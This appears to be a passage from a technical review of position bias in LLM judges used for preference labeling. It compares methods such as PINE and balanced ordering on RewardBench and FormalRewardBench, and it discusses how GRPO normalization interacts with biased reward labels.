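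4. Repeat this in every layer of the model.

Ziqi Wang and colleagues prove that the output is the same in either order, because no step uses the original order. The third step averages attention over the length of each response. When Wang's team summed it instead, the judge's position bias turned into a length bias. The proof covers only order, so a judge could still favor a response because the prompt calls it "A".

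PINE was tested on RewardBench with Llama 3 and Qwen models. The table shows their accuracy on the reasoning questions, with the average of the two fixed orders added.

| Judge | Correct first | Correct second | Average | Shuffled order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
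| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Ziqi Wang and colleagues compare PINE with the shuffled order and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. A random shuffle should score close to the average of the two fixed orders. But four of the shuffled scores in the table are lower than both fixed-order scores, so something other than order must have lowered them.

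The average is probably a fairer baseline, and PINE's gains over it are smaller and less consistent. PINE beats the average by 6.4 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and by 0.2 for Llama 3 8B, but falls 6.9 points below it for Qwen 1.5 72B. On the full benchmark, PINE is within two points of the average for seven of the nine models.

Judging a pair with PINE takes about twice as long as an ordinary verdict, roughly the same time as judging the pair in both orders. For Llama 3 8B, PINE gave 73.4% accuracy on reasoning and 66.7% on the full benchmark, compared with 69.0% and 65.9% for combining the two orders. PINE also requires access to the model's internal computation, so a developer cannot apply it to a judge available only through a company's interface.

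Blocking attention between the responses also makes order irrelevant if the model treats them as having the same position. But this makes the responses harder to compare, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy on reasoning was only 56.5% with this method.

### Consistent and wrong

A judge that is guaranteed to ignore order can still make bad choices. For example, a judge that always picked the response with more spelling mistakes would pass every swap test.

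Ulusan and colleagues give real examples in FormalRewardBench. The last column shows how often a judge was right on the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders.

| Judge | Same choice in both orders | Right in both | Wrong in both | Right when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.9% | 59.8% | 5.1% | 92% |
| Selene-1-70B | 78.4% | 44.4% | 34.0% | 57% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 76.0% | 35.2% | 40.8% | 46% |
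| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 98.4% | 0% | 98.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 is the least consistent judge in the table and by far the most accurate. Dropping flipped pairs would leave a small but reliable set of labels from Opus, and a larger set from CompassJudger in which more than half the labels were wrong.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score of exactly 0% suggests that it consistently selected the wrong proof, but it could also mean that the model often gave no usable verdict, if the benchmark counted this as an error. CompassJudger is a clearer case because its performance depended on the kind of error. It was right in both orders on every pair where the wrong answer was Python code instead of a formal proof, but on only 2% of pairs where the wrong proof was long and looked sophisticated.

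Removing an order effect can still improve accuracy if the effect was causing many mistakes. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested this with judges that choose a score from a list of descriptions. Six judges each scored the same texts ten times, either with the descriptions in a fixed order or with every score appearing equally often in each position in the list. Both methods averaged ten scores, so any difference came from varying the order.

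The balanced order significantly improved correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for strongly biased judges. The fixed order was never significantly better. For GPT-OSS-20B, which favored the first description, the correlation rose by 0.075 on stories and 0.083 on news summaries. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position bias and gained about 0.02 on each, but only the gain on summaries was statistically significant.

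Ten random orders did about as well as exact balance, and three gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement from ten. The size of the benefit depends on the judge, so a developer can try a few orders on a sample with human labels before paying for more.

### From biased labels to trained models

The most important question for training is how much a position effect in the labels changes the reward model and the chatbot trained with it. It seems no one has published an experiment that changes only the order in which responses are shown for labeling, trains a model on each version of the labels, and compares the results.

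The closest evidence is the comparison of swapped and unswapped training data for HelpSteer2-Preference. It tests how an imbalance in the data affects a trained joint model, but not a chatbot, and it doesn't separate the effect of order from that of extra examples. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* randomizes the order of responses when a joint judge provides rewards for training another model. It says this further reduces position bias, but doesn't report a comparison with a fixed order.

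In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, reordering the score descriptions changed the top-ranked response for 15% to 41% of prompts. A developer who trained on the top-ranked responses would therefore train on different text for those prompts, but the study doesn't test whether the resulting model would be better or worse.

The effect on a chatbot probably depends on whether position changes the ranking of responses or only the size of the gaps between their rewards. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method used to train both J1 and FairJudge, takes the rewards for several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If balanced labels halve the gaps, so that the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, GRPO converts them to the same three numbers.

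GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so it would undo much of the shrinkage in reward gaps that balanced labels cause. Random errors in the reward model would still matter more, because the true gaps would be smaller. Methods that don't divide by the standard deviation would keep the shrinkage. Rescaling can't correct a reversed ranking, which a reward model may learn if one model's responses always appeared in the favored slot.

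Suppose instead that a joint judge with a b of 2 supplies the rewards by comparing each new response with a fixed reference answer, always with the new response first. A response equal to the reference wins 88.1% of the time, and one better by 1 wins 95.3%. The difference is 7 percentage points, compared with 23 for a judge with no position effect, so the chatbot gets a much weaker signal about which response is better. Randomizing the order stops every new response from getting the same advantage, but position still adds noise to individual rewards.

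A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run because LLM judges can label every pair in both orders. A developer could choose pairs that compare two different models, label them with a judge that has a large position effect, and build three datasets from the same verdicts. One would always put the same model's response first, one would use a random order, and one would include both orders. The developer could then train identical reward models on the three datasets and use each to train a chatbot, which would show how much of the position effect remains at each stage.
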